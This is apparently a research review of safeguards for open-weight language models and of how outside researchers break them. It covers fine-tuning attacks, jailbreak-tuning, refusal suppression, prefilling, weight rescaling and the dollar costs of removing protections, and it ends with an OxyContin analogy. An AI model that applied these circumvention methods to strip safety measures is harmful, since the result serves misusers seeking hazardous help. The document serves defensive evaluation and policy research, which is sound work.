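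The filtered models were as good as the unfiltered one at unrelated subjects. The team attacked them with 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, which took 17 hours on two high-end chips. Filtering resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the best defences added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't make the filtered models any more knowledgeable about hazardous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text.

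The main weakness of the filtered models is that they can use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues measured this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using an abstract, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already find the right document may not gain much from a model's help with reading it, though this argument is weaker for long technical procedures than for simple facts.

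The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, hoping this would be harder to correct than ignorance. It gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models still learned from the false documents how biologists write.

Filtering relies on the attacker having neither a large collection of hazardous text nor the particular documents they need. It also has to happen before pretraining, so it can't protect a model that already exists. The models in these experiments were fairly weak for their size, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered one answered half of the standard biology questions correctly. A stronger model might work out more of the removed material from the text that remains.

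### Suppression during pretraining

Filters miss things, and a model can pick up part of a forbidden subject from neighbouring ones. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use the discarded documents to push back. Their model trains normally on the filtered text, but every 50 steps it takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the documents that the filter removed:

θ_new = θ + cη ∇L_removed(θ)

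L_removed is the prediction loss on those documents, and c sets the strength of the suppression. The plus sign means the step makes the model worse at predicting them. Doing this to a finished model tends to damage its other abilities, but during pretraining the ordinary steps in between keep repairing the damage.

Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject, for safety and convenience. They trained models of four sizes, then fine-tuned each one on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. At 113 million parameters, this took 0.13 million tokens of fine-tuning with filtering alone and 0.39 million with suppression, about three times as many. At 1 billion parameters, it took 0.10 million and 2.09 million, a difference of just over 20 times. Suppression's advantage grew with each increase in size, which is encouraging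 because most defences have only been tried on small models.

The side effects were small. The largest model predicted general text almost as well as the unfiltered one. It lost more in biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep, but only slightly more than it would have lost from filtering alone.

The barrier is still low in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. The figure for filtering alone also looks hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. Much of the difference probably comes from when an attack is counted as successful. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, well before it has learned enough to answer hard questions. On medical questions, the largest suppressed model still scored lower than the filtered one when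 the attack ended.

One of the team's side experiments shows that judging a defence before an attack can be misleading. Training software tracks running averages of recent gradients. When ordinary and suppression steps shared these averages, the model seemed to have forgotten far more medicine, but almost all of the difference vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

DETER assumes an attacker with a limited budget who fine-tunes on text from the forbidden subject. Glarou and Jaggi let this attacker use the most efficient training settings they tested, but didn't try every other kind of tampering. They pretrained each model only once, and nobody yet knows whether the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger or in subjects that are actually dangerous.

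### Deceptive answers after tampering

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a method developed at Microsoft that trains a model to give fluent but wrong answers when an attacker suppresses its refusals. The method assumes that the suppression will succeed and doesn't try to prevent it. An attacker who can't tell the good answers from the bad ones has little use for either, especially where testing an answer takes time and money.

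The training again relies on a simulated attack. If A(θ) stands for the weights after refusal suppression, the objective is in outline

minimise L_decoy(A(θ)) + L_refusal(θ) + L_benign(θ)

The first term trains the attacked model to produce decoys, which are answers with a critical detail changed but the same tone, length and format. The other two keep the released model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones as before. All three terms act on the same weights.

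Russinovich used a harmless marker phrase to test whether a model can learn a habit that appears only after someone edits the model. A model trained under simulated attack produced the phrase in 0.55% of its answers before a real attack and in 99.98% afterwards. A model that learned the phrase in the ordinary way produced it in 78.31% of its answers before the attack and in 0.14% afterwards.

Russinovich then applied the full method to eight open-weight models from five families, and seven met the targets set in advance. After refusal suppression, between 51% and 90% of these seven models' answers to hazardous requests contained a flaw that an AI judge considered fatal to the procedure. Attacked models without the defence make mistakes too, so the difference in rates between defended and undefended models is more useful. It ranged from 27 to 84 percentage points.

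An attacker can counter this defence by asking the same question many times and keeping whatever the answers agree on. With 64 answers per question, this recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests put to one 14-billion-parameter model, and for considerably more with some other models. If the attacker could also check each detail, the share for that model rose to 41.7%. The defence is therefore weakest against experts, who are best able to check the details but need the model's help least.

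A false detail in a chemical procedure might make the procedure fail safely, but it might also cause an explosion or a poisoning. Russinovich says that using decoy answers safely would require stricter control over them than the experiments had. Researchers who remove refusals for legitimate reasons would presumably get false answers too.

*Fool's Gold* assumes that the attacker has no independent source of correct information, so it doesn't cover attackers who fine-tune the model on verified hazardous answers. It also offers no extra protection against jailbreaks, because the released model is meant to behave like the original until someone tampers with it. The original must stay private, since an attacker could use a public undefended copy instead. The method therefore can't protect a model that is already public.

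## How well do these methods hold up when other researchers attack them?

Most defences added to a finished model fail when outside researchers attack them, sometimes under attacks that the defences' inventors had reported as unsuccessful. A few make attacks less reliable or less effective, but the most resistant one, TAR, also greatly reduces the model's ordinary ability. Outside researchers have tested data filtering far less, and an October 2026 test did not settle how useful it is.

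### Repeating the inventors' own attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested TAR, which rehearses fine-tuning attacks during training, and RepNoise, which pushes the model's representations of harmful text towards noise. The team, from Princeton and Google, included Peter Henderson, who had helped invent the rehearsal approach. They attacked the models that the developers of TAR and RepNoise had released, using only the kinds of attack that those developers said their methods could resist.

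The original evaluation of RepNoise used the attack's training examples in a fixed order, so every run produced the same result. Qi's team shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. In two of the three versions of the attack, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one, and a real attacker can keep trying until a run works. The original result fell within the range of the new ones, so it was reported accurately, but it was only one of many possible outcomes.

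The team repeated three attacks from the original TAR paper. According to that paper, two had failed completely and the third had raised the model's score on biosecurity questions to about 45%. Over five runs, the highest score from each attack was above 60%, compared with about 70% for the undefended model.

Other small changes helped the attacker. Attacks on both defences succeeded more consistently when the team replaced the inventors' training software with a standard program. A minor change to the training schedule had the same effect on TAR. Qi and colleagues traced this to the first few steps of an attack, when the TAR model produces enormous gradients that can destabilise the weights and ruin the model. An attack that avoided this early instability recovered most of the lost knowledge. TAR's inventors had already revised it because an early spike in the attacker's loss didn't last,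 but much of the protection apparently still came from such a spike.

### Hidden knowledge and side effects

The inventors of both methods described them as removing harmful information. Qi and colleagues reasoned that if a model has lost some knowledge, training it on unrelated material shouldn't bring that knowledge back. But training the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its willingness and ability to answer harmful questions, and training the TAR model on text it was supposed to remember restored much of its biosecurity score. Both models had evidently kept much of the harmful information.

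The question format also affected the scores. The first TAR model the researchers tested scored about 25% on biosecurity questions in the usual test format, no better than guessing. When they asked the same questions as a chat and read the model's full answers, it scored above 45% before any attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues then released a corrected model. They had found, independently of this test, that biology text had slipped into the material the model was meant to keep. The new model no longer did better in the chat format, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on school maths problems, against 74.4% for the undefended model, and 21.1% on programming, against 54.7%. It also followed other kinds of harmful instruction more often, with a compliance rate of 18.8% on one test, against 4.3% for the undefended model.

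The inventors of TAR made more modest claims over time. Qi and colleagues quote a claim that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 training steps, but in the abstract of the published paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to "hundreds of steps". They thank several members of Qi's team for discussions, and still describe TAR as the first method to withstand the tests in their own paper. Hossain and colleagues note that, according to a review by Casper and colleagues, inventors in this field often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best result under outside testing is several hundred.

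### One set of attacks for many models

Qi's team studied two defences in detail. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to compare many models under the same conditions. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 with different published defences. The nine attacks ranged from fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken safety by accident, to directly altering a model's internal activity.

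For each pair of model and attack, the team ran an automatic search over 40 combinations of settings, for a total of 21 × 9 × 40 = 7,560 trials. They kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability. They graded harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were.

Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to be susceptible to a particular jailbreak, was the most severe attack on 14 of the 21 models and had an average score of 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82, so an attacker would lose little by using the simpler method.

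TAR was the most resistant of the five defended models, reducing the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. But it scored about 18% on the general-ability test before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Both attackers and honest users would therefore have to start from a much weaker model.

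CRL, a defence that separates a model's representations of harmful and harmless text, kept the model's ability intact. It gave some protection against accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, lowering the average score afterwards from 0.35 to 0.26. Under malicious attacks, the average score was 0.85, the same as with no defence.

The team also applied seven defences to three models themselves, using the settings from the original papers. On two of the models, four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others. Two defences cut the Llama models' general ability scores from around 40% to below 10%, and the attacks still mostly worked.

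Some defences did much better against a weaker attack that used few training steps and mostly harmless data. When the researchers tuned the Booster defence against this attack, the harmfulness score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model and from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Against a full-strength attack, the tuned defences still left scores of at least 0.82. A defence like this might therefore help a company that fine-tunes a model on data with a few bad examples, but it would do little to stop someone who wants a harmful model.

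TamperBench has so far tested only defences meant to preserve refusals, mostly on small models. Early trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters produced scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so larger models don't seem to resist attacks any better. Stephen Casper, one of the TamperBench researchers, had helped develop one of the five published defences, which did no better than most.

### Attackers who know the defence

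TamperBench searches over settings but uses the same kinds of attack on every model. An attacker who has read about a defence can design an attack to get round it, which security researchers call an adaptive attack. *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys 15 defences against harmful fine-tuning and argues that each relies on one of two strategies. Some, such as TAR and RepNoise, try to keep harmful training from making progress, while others, such as SEAM, let it make progress but cause the model's general competence to collapse.

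The inventors had mostly prepared for an attacker who trains a model only to be harmful, but real attackers also want it to be competent. The team therefore designed an attack that trains for both from the start, and used it without further tuning on six of the defences, most of them on three different base models. The share of harmful answers rose by 20 to 74 percentage points. Average scores on four ordinary tests changed by −1.8 to +6.5 points, except in one defended model, which improved by 26 points, presumably because the attack repaired damage the defence had done.

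Some defences may have kept a little of their effect. On Llama 2, the oldest base model, harmful answers rose by only 20 points with Booster and 23 with CTRAP, a self-destructing defence, compared with about 70 with three other defences. Zloczower and colleagues say that their approach also covers TAR, RepNoise and SEAM, but they didn't test this by attacking any of them. They also measured how much more harmful each model became, not how much extra work the defence caused the attacker.

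The researchers suspect that the problem isn't limited to any one method. They argue that if a defence only blocks access to a harmful capability, the model still has that capability and an attacker can look for another way to reach it. They think lasting protection may require removing the capability itself.

### Attacks without any training

If a model still has the knowledge, an attacker may not need to train it. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained their own versions of the defences TAR and SEAM on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, then tried refusal suppression on these and the ordinary model. The table gives the share of harmful requests answered on three standard tests, before and after refusal suppression.

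| Test | Ordinary model | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% or 68% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% or 77% |

SEAM gave very little protection, which isn't surprising because it is designed to penalize training and this attack involves none. TAR appears to do better, but it's hard to say by how much because the paper gives two different figures for it on AdvBench and on HarmBench. In a later experiment with another automatic judge and a separate set of BeaverTails questions, refusal suppression succeeded 83% of the time against the TAR model and 99% against the ordinary model. TAR's resistance also varied between model families. On a small Gemma model from Google, the attack succeeded 76% of the time with TAR and 93% without it.

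The figures in the table also favor the attacker, because the team tried 96 versions of the attack and counted a request as answered if any version produced a harmful reply. With one version, chosen using other questions, the BeaverTails rate was 58% for SEAM but only 6% for TAR. A patient attacker could get most of the effect of the full search with ten versions, but would still have to work out which replies were useful.

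The defences again reduced general ability. On a broad test of knowledge, the ordinary model scored 68.0%, the SEAM model 63.0% and the TAR model 47.4%. Both defended models wrongly refused about 2.5% of harmless instructions, while the ordinary model refused almost none. Refusal suppression changed the knowledge scores by no more than 1.5 points, so the attacker lost almost none of the model's knowledge.

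Kuo and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning, which applies TAR's idea to refusal suppression. The developer repeatedly suppresses the model's refusals during training and adjusts the original weights so that the altered copy becomes worse at producing harmful answers. On the Gemma model, this reduced the attack success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model then refused 11% of harmless instructions. When the team combined the remedy with TAR on the larger Llama model, refusal suppression succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 99% on the ordinary model, and a fairly mild fine-tuning attack succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 77%.

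*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, supports the same conclusion with different models. It tests a recent Qwen model, a small Llama model with a self-destructing safeguard, and SafeLM, a small model whose developers built safety into its pretraining. Refusal suppression substantially increased the rate of harmful answers, as did malicious instructions combined with prefilling (writing the start of the model's reply for it). This suggests that moving safety training earlier doesn't by itself solve the problem, at least in a small model.

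TAR and SEAM were designed to resist fine-tuning, not every kind of tampering. But attackers have no reason to limit themselves to fine-tuning, and refusal suppression takes less effort than the attacks these methods were built to resist.

### A challenge to data filtering

Refusal suppression should be much less useful against a model that never learned the hazardous material. An attacker has to teach such a model the material, so its resistance depends on how quickly it learns. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model with no information about a subject can still learn it very fast. Domenic Rosati had previously led the work on RepNoise.

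They prove the point with a model that has one weight, a. The question x is either 1 or −1, the right answer is equal to x, and the model's output is a × x. At release a = 0, so the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The loss works out as

L(a) = ½(a − 1)²

and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 therefore moves the weight to 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1, and the model answers every question correctly. No real language model is this simple, but the example is enough to rule out a general guarantee. If all we know is that the information is missing, we can't promise that an attacker will need more than one step.

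The speed of learning can also depend on details of the weights that have no effect on the model's answers. Suppose the output is a × b × x. Tripling a and dividing b by three leaves the product, and so every answer, exactly as it was. But if g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product, a small training step changes the product by about

−η × g × (a² + b²)

When a and b are both 1, the sum in brackets is 2. When a = 3 and b = ⅓, it is about 9.1, so the second model learns more than four times as fast as the first, although the two were indistinguishable beforehand.

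Large language models have many weights that can be rescaled in a similar way. Rosati and colleagues tried this on two of O'Brien and colleagues' Deep Ignorance models, one trained on strictly filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They rescaled the filtered model to learn faster and the unfiltered one to learn more slowly, then trained each version on 1,173 biosecurity questions and tested it on another 100.

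| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on the 100 other questions | Typical number of updates to reach 60% on the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed down | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, original | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, speeded up | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

After rescaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the original unfiltered one. Slowing down the unfiltered model's learning made that model look more resistant than the original filtered model, even though the unfiltered model had seen all the hazardous text. Rescaling requires no extra data or training, so an attacker could do it easily. In a much smaller model from which the team had tried to erase some knowledge, rescaling cut the number of updates needed to relearn that knowledge from 280 to 25, though this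 result comes from a single run.

This is good evidence that learning speed is an unreliable measure of how much a model has forgotten, but weaker evidence that filtering doesn't work. A 6-point gap remained on the questions the models had not trained on, which are the better test because a model can memorise the training questions. With only 100 such questions, the gap could be real or due to chance. The team never sped up the unfiltered model, which might have moved ahead again if they had. They used a single, simple training algorithm, and other algorithms may respond differently to rescaling. They also averaged over just three runs, which differed only in the order of the questions.

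The attack was short too, with 293 updates on multiple-choice questions, compared with 10,000 steps in O'Brien and colleagues' own attack. Models can also score well on these questions without knowing the biology, so some of the improvement in every version may have come from learning how to take the test. Rosati and colleagues suggest at one point that filtering may provide "little to no" tamper resistance, but their evidence better supports their conclusion that filtering can still be useful and that missing information alone can't guarantee protection.

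### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts with a precise claim about which attackers the safeguard should stop. Qi and colleagues compare this to the ratings for household safes. A safe rated TL-15 has to withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly specify which kinds of tampering a model can withstand, on what hardware and for how much training.

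The testers then need to try hard to break the safeguard within those limits, by designing attacks for the particular defence, searching for good settings and repeating each attack several times. The best attack matters more than the average one, because attackers will use whatever works. The original TAR results on biosecurity were averaged over 28 attacks, of which 20 were variations on fine-tuning with the same data. Only two used a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and largely broke the defence, so they barely affected the average.

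Researchers should test defended and undefended models with equally strong attacks, including any rescaling that makes learning faster. Testing only against fine-tuning is too narrow for a safeguard meant for a public release. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends tests at the level of prompts, internal activity and weights before a developer publishes a model.

Testers also have to measure ordinary ability before and after the attack. The first measurement shows how much ability the defence takes away from honest users, and it should cover enough subjects to catch a collapse in mathematics or harmless biology. The second shows whether the attacker has ended up with anything useful. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on lost ability, the most harmful-looking version of one Qwen model scored only 18% on the general-ability test, down from 59%. Testers also need to check the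 harmfulness scores, since the results for TAR changed so much with the judge and the format of the questions.

Finally, it helps to measure during the attack. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, tracks a model's safety and ability throughout fine-tuning and combines them into a single measure of resistance. Measuring only at the beginning and the end can't show whether a safeguard failed within a minute or lasted until the attacker's budget had nearly run out.

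## How much does a safeguard cost to break, and how long does the cost last?

Data filtering is the most durable safeguard that researchers have tested on a language model with several billion parameters, and an attacker can probably undo it with $50 to $200 of computing. The cost of undoing a safeguard falls each year as chips and training methods improve. It seems to be higher for larger models, but perhaps not by enough to deter someone with a few thousand dollars. Anyone who pays it can also share the altered model, so others don't have to pay again.

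### From training steps to dollars

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in training steps, which give little idea of who could carry out an attack. The circumvention cost, meaning the money, time and skill needed to undo a safeguard, gives a better idea. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* (2026), an essay on biological risks, estimates that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning the Deep Ignorance models resisted cost about $200. Those models' training data excluded most hazardous biology.

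Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost nearer $50 in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They read the reported 17 hours on two chips as the total time for four separate attacks, so each attack takes a little under 10 chip-hours, at $5 per chip-hour. All four would cost about $170, so the higher estimate may cover the whole set. Casper and colleagues also think thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars and take minutes. At $50 for 10,000 steps, the several hundred steps that the best other defences withstand would cost a few dollars.

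These figures exclude the cost of finding hazardous text to train on and of learning how to fine-tune a model. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether getting the data is a real obstacle. The computing cost is uncertain too. The longest attack tried on the Deep Ignorance models ran for 10,000 steps, so a full recovery might take more. But the rescaling trick that Rosati and colleagues used on the same models suggests that a cleverer attack might take less.

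### The ceiling set by training from scratch

An attacker won't pay more to break a safeguard than it would cost to train a comparable model from scratch, which limits how much protection any safeguard can give. The real limit is probably lower, because most of pretraining teaches a model things the attacker doesn't need, while fine-tuning can concentrate on the hazardous part.

The essay illustrates the ceiling with Evo 2, a model with 40 billion parameters that learned from the DNA of more than 128,000 species and cost roughly $10 million to train. If the only improvement is that chips give 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, training a comparable model will cost more than $100,000 for over 13 years. Better training methods may also cut the computing needed by a factor of 3 each year, for a combined decline of 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 times a year. At that rate, the cost falls below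 $100,000 in a little over three years and below $10,000 in about five. (The essay gives about four and six years, but its own rates imply the shorter times.)

### Keeping the price above $10,000 for three years

Because prices fall, a safeguard has to cost more than the attacker's budget on the day of release. The cost it needs at the start is

cost today = budget × (yearly decline)^years

For an attacker with $10,000 and a developer who wants three years of protection, this gives

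$10,000 × 1.4³ ≈ $27,000 at the slower rate

$10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $740,000 at the faster rate

The cost of breaking the safeguard would have to rise from $200 to about 140 times that amount in the first case and 3,700 times in the second.

A larger model might provide some of that increase. The essay assumes that the circumvention cost, C, follows a power law:

C = C₀ × (N/N₀)^k

N is the model's number of parameters, and C₀ is the known cost of breaking a model with N₀ parameters. The exponent k determines how quickly the cost grows with size. If breaking a 7-billion-parameter model costs $200, breaking a 70-billion-parameter model costs $2,000 when k is 1 and $20,000 when k is 2.

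The cost of a training step is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so k is about 1 if large and small models need the same number of steps, and higher only if larger models need more. Solving the formula for k gives the values a developer would need to keep the cost of breaking the safeguard above $10,000 for three years.

| Cost to break a 7-billion-parameter model today | k needed at 70 billion, slower decline | k needed at 70 billion, faster decline | k needed at 700 billion, slower decline | k needed at 700 billion, faster decline |
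|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2.74 | 4.17 | 1.37 | 2.09 |
| $200 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 1.07 | 1.78 |
| $1,000 | 1.44 | 2.87 | 0.72 | 1.43 |
| $10,000 | 0.44 | 1.87 | 0.22 | 0.93 |

### How fast will the price fall?

The slower rate has good support. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the computing power a dollar buys rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a likely range of 36% to 66%. At 49%, the safeguard would have to cost about $33,000 to break today instead of $27,000.

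The factor of 3 for better methods is much less certain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at the same number, but derives it from the falling price of running models rather than training them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the cost of matching an existing model's ability falls, which is the rate that matters to someone training a substitute. Its estimate of 60 times a year depends on subjective weights. If that estimate were right, and chips kept improving, a $10 million training run would cost less than $10,000 in about 19 months.

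Progress may also be slower for the models an attacker could afford. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a 2025 argument that most of the measured progress came from a few methods whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If these methods help large training runs most, the cost of small runs may have fallen much more slowly than the average.

The essay applies the faster rate both to training a new model and to breaking an old one, but these are different costs. Better pretraining methods make new models cheaper, but an attacker still has to retrain the existing model's weights and saves money only if fine-tuning improves too. If fine-tuning doesn't improve, a safeguard on Evo 2 that costs $27,000 to break today would cost $10,000 to break in three years, while training a comparable model would still cost about $135,000. The safeguard would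 meet its target without ever having cost $740,000 to break. But attack methods do improve, so $27,000 is probably too low and $740,000 is a cautious upper figure.

### Does the price rise with model size?

The essay treats k as the most important unknown and reports finding no published measurements of it. It suggests that k might be below 1, because larger models learn from fewer examples and may be able to infer missing knowledge from related subjects. Several measurements are now available, and they imply values of k both above and below 1.

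Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn to predict hidden parts of protein sequences, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They left viral proteins out of the training data, then fine-tuned the models on the missing proteins until each predicted viral sequences as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The fine-tuning took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations) at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. Fine-tuning the largest model cost between $47 and $79.

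The midpoints of these ranges imply that k is about 1.3. Larger models learned faster per step, as the essay predicted, but filtering had also put them further behind. The growth may be slowing, since k is about 1.7 between the first two sizes and 1.0 between the last two. The 1.0 is rough because the team tested the largest model at only four points during the attack. If k stays between 1.0 and 1.3, undoing the filtering in a model the size of Evo 2 would cost roughly $800 to $1,800.

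Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, which used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject, allow a similar calculation for language models. The number of fine-tuning tokens times the number of parameters gives a rough measure of the computing an attacker needs.

| Safeguard | Model sizes | Approximate k |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering viral proteins | 150 million to 3 billion | 1.3 |
| Filtering medical documents | 113 million to 1 billion | 0.9 |
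| Unlearning after pretraining | 113 million to 1 billion | 0.9 |
| Filtering plus suppression during pretraining | 113 million to 1 billion | 1.8 |

Suppression is the only one of these methods that comes close to the values needed at the faster rate of decline. But at the prices Maiwald and colleagues used, restoring the largest suppressed model's ability to predict medical papers cost only about four cents. Even if k stayed at 1.8 up to 700 billion parameters, which nobody has tested, the cost would be only about $5,000. A stricter definition of recovery would raise that figure.

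In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that the fine-tuning needed to undo filtering or unlearning was a smaller share of pretraining compute in larger models. The share fell faster for unlearning. In their experiments, with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, pretraining compute grew roughly with the square of model size, so a falling share implies that k is below 2. In their largest models, undoing the strictest kind of filtering, which removes individual words and parts of words instead of whole documents, took 13 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning.

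A larger loss of knowledge doesn't necessarily make a model more expensive to retrain. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found that the gap in hazardous knowledge between filtered and unfiltered models widened steadily from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But they used only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning to test how well the gap survived, and they expected a larger attack to restore some of the missing knowledge. These models are all far smaller than the 70- or 700-billion-parameter models in the essay's examples, so any figure for a frontier model is an extrapolation.

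### Who is put off by the price?

For biological weapons, a safeguard that costs $10,000 to break may stop few of the people who could carry out an attack. An attacker also has to make the agent in a laboratory and turn it into a weapon, and the essay argues that anyone able to pay for this may not be deterred by another $10,000 for computing.

Most misusers don't have to pay at all, because one expert can break the safeguard and publish an uncensored variant for everyone. If 1,000 people use a copy that cost $27,000 to make, that is $27 each, and the publisher may charge them nothing. The protection therefore depends mostly on how much the best-equipped person willing to publish would spend, rather than on the average misuser's budget. Removing refusals costs a few dollars, and people already routinely publish the resulting models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports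 that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals appeared after its release, and Casper (2025) notes in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that a keyword search is enough to find such models.

A high price could still mean that fewer people publish models with the safeguard removed. Hobbyists are unlikely to spend $27,000 to remove refusals, and someone who spent that much to build a weapon would have good reason to keep the model secret. The first expensive safeguard might therefore protect against ordinary misusers for longer than the simple calculation suggests, unless a well-funded group publishes a broken model on principle or for prestige.

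Skill is a separate barrier, and AI agents are lowering it. Fine-tuning a model takes some engineering knowledge, but the AI industry is trying to automate this kind of work. The essay argues that once an agent can do the engineering, the cost of computing is almost all that remains of tamper resistance. It doesn't measure how far this has gone. The agent might refuse to help, but an attacker could use one whose refusals someone had already removed.

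The best argument for safeguards that are easy to break is that many people give up at the first obstacle. Someone who is just curious or angry may not spend an evening and $50 on retraining a model, even if they could. Developers can try to include this in their risk estimates. A research abstract listed by MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, proposes that a developer first measure the effort needed to evade an AI assistant's safeguards, then use a quantitative model to estimate how much misuse that effort would prevent. The second step requires knowing how many people give up at each level of effort, and there seems to be no published measurement of this for people who misuse open-weight models.

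Casual misusers are probably most common where the harm takes little specialist knowledge, such as harassment or simple fraud. Data filtering does little against these harms, so developers have to rely on refusals. Removing refusals costs a few dollars, and a misuser can avoid even that by using an uncensored variant. The main remaining obstacle for a casual misuser is then the trouble of finding the variant and getting it to run.

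## What happened when OxyContin was made harder to crush?

Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% after its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a pill that was hard to crush. But heroin deaths began to rise the following month, and researchers found no fall in total overdose deaths over the next few years. By 2017, the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common had larger increases in deaths involving cocaine and fentanyl, an opioid about 50 times stronger than heroin. National surveys and death records cover several years before and after the change to OxyContin, but there seem to be no comparable figures for people who misuse AI.

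### The old pill and the new one

Purdue introduced OxyContin in 1996 as a pill that releases the opioid oxycodone slowly enough to relieve pain for 12 hours. Each pill therefore had to hold a large dose. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) gives a range of 10 to 80 milligrams, compared with 2.5 to 10 for Percocet, another oxycodone pill. Crushing OxyContin destroyed the slow release, so a person could swallow, snort or inject the whole dose at once. This produced a more intense high and a greater risk of addiction and fatal overdose.

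Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first expected the slow release to deter misusers. The original label wrongly stated that OxyContin was less open to abuse than other opioids, and Purdue made this claim central to its marketing. According to Alpert and colleagues, the company pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading users about the risk of addiction, which led to a $600 million settlement. Sales still exceeded $3 billion in 2010.

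The FDA approved the new version in April 2010. Crushing it produced a gummy substance instead of a fine powder. Patients who swallowed it whole got the same pain relief at the same price as before. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, an analysis of the company's internal documents, links Purdue's renewed interest in a crush-resistant pill to closer federal scrutiny of opioid makers in the late 2000s.

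Purdue stopped shipping the old pill on 5 August 2010 and started shipping the new one on 9 August, without telling the public. Pharmacies used up their stock of the old pill over the following months, and its share of OxyContin prescriptions fell from 7.4% in January 2011 to 0.6% by December.

The switch was unusually abrupt and complete. Purdue was the only legal maker, so once it stopped making the old pill, no competitor could supply it. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it this way.

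### What misusers did next

The 40% figure comes from a large US household survey of whether people had used OxyContin without a prescription or only for the feeling it caused. Misuse fell by nearly half in the quarter of states where it had initially been most common, and rose slightly in the quarter where it had been least common.

In *Abuse-Deterrent Formulations and the Prescription Opioid Abuse Epidemic in the United States*, Cicero and Ellis (2015) surveyed a group with more serious problems, 10,784 patients who were entering treatment for opioid addiction between 2009 and mid-2014. In early 2009, 45.1% of new patients had misused OxyContin in the past month. The share fell to 26.0% by late 2012, then stayed between 25% and 30%.

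To find out why, the researchers interviewed 244 patients and asked the 153 who had ever misused the original pill whether the new version had affected their choice of drugs.

| Answer | People | Share of the 153 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept misusing OxyContin | 51 | 33.3% |
| Replaced it with other drugs | 51 | 33.3% |
| Had not used it enough for the change to matter | 46 | 30.1% |
| Stopped misusing drugs altogether | 5 | 3.3% |

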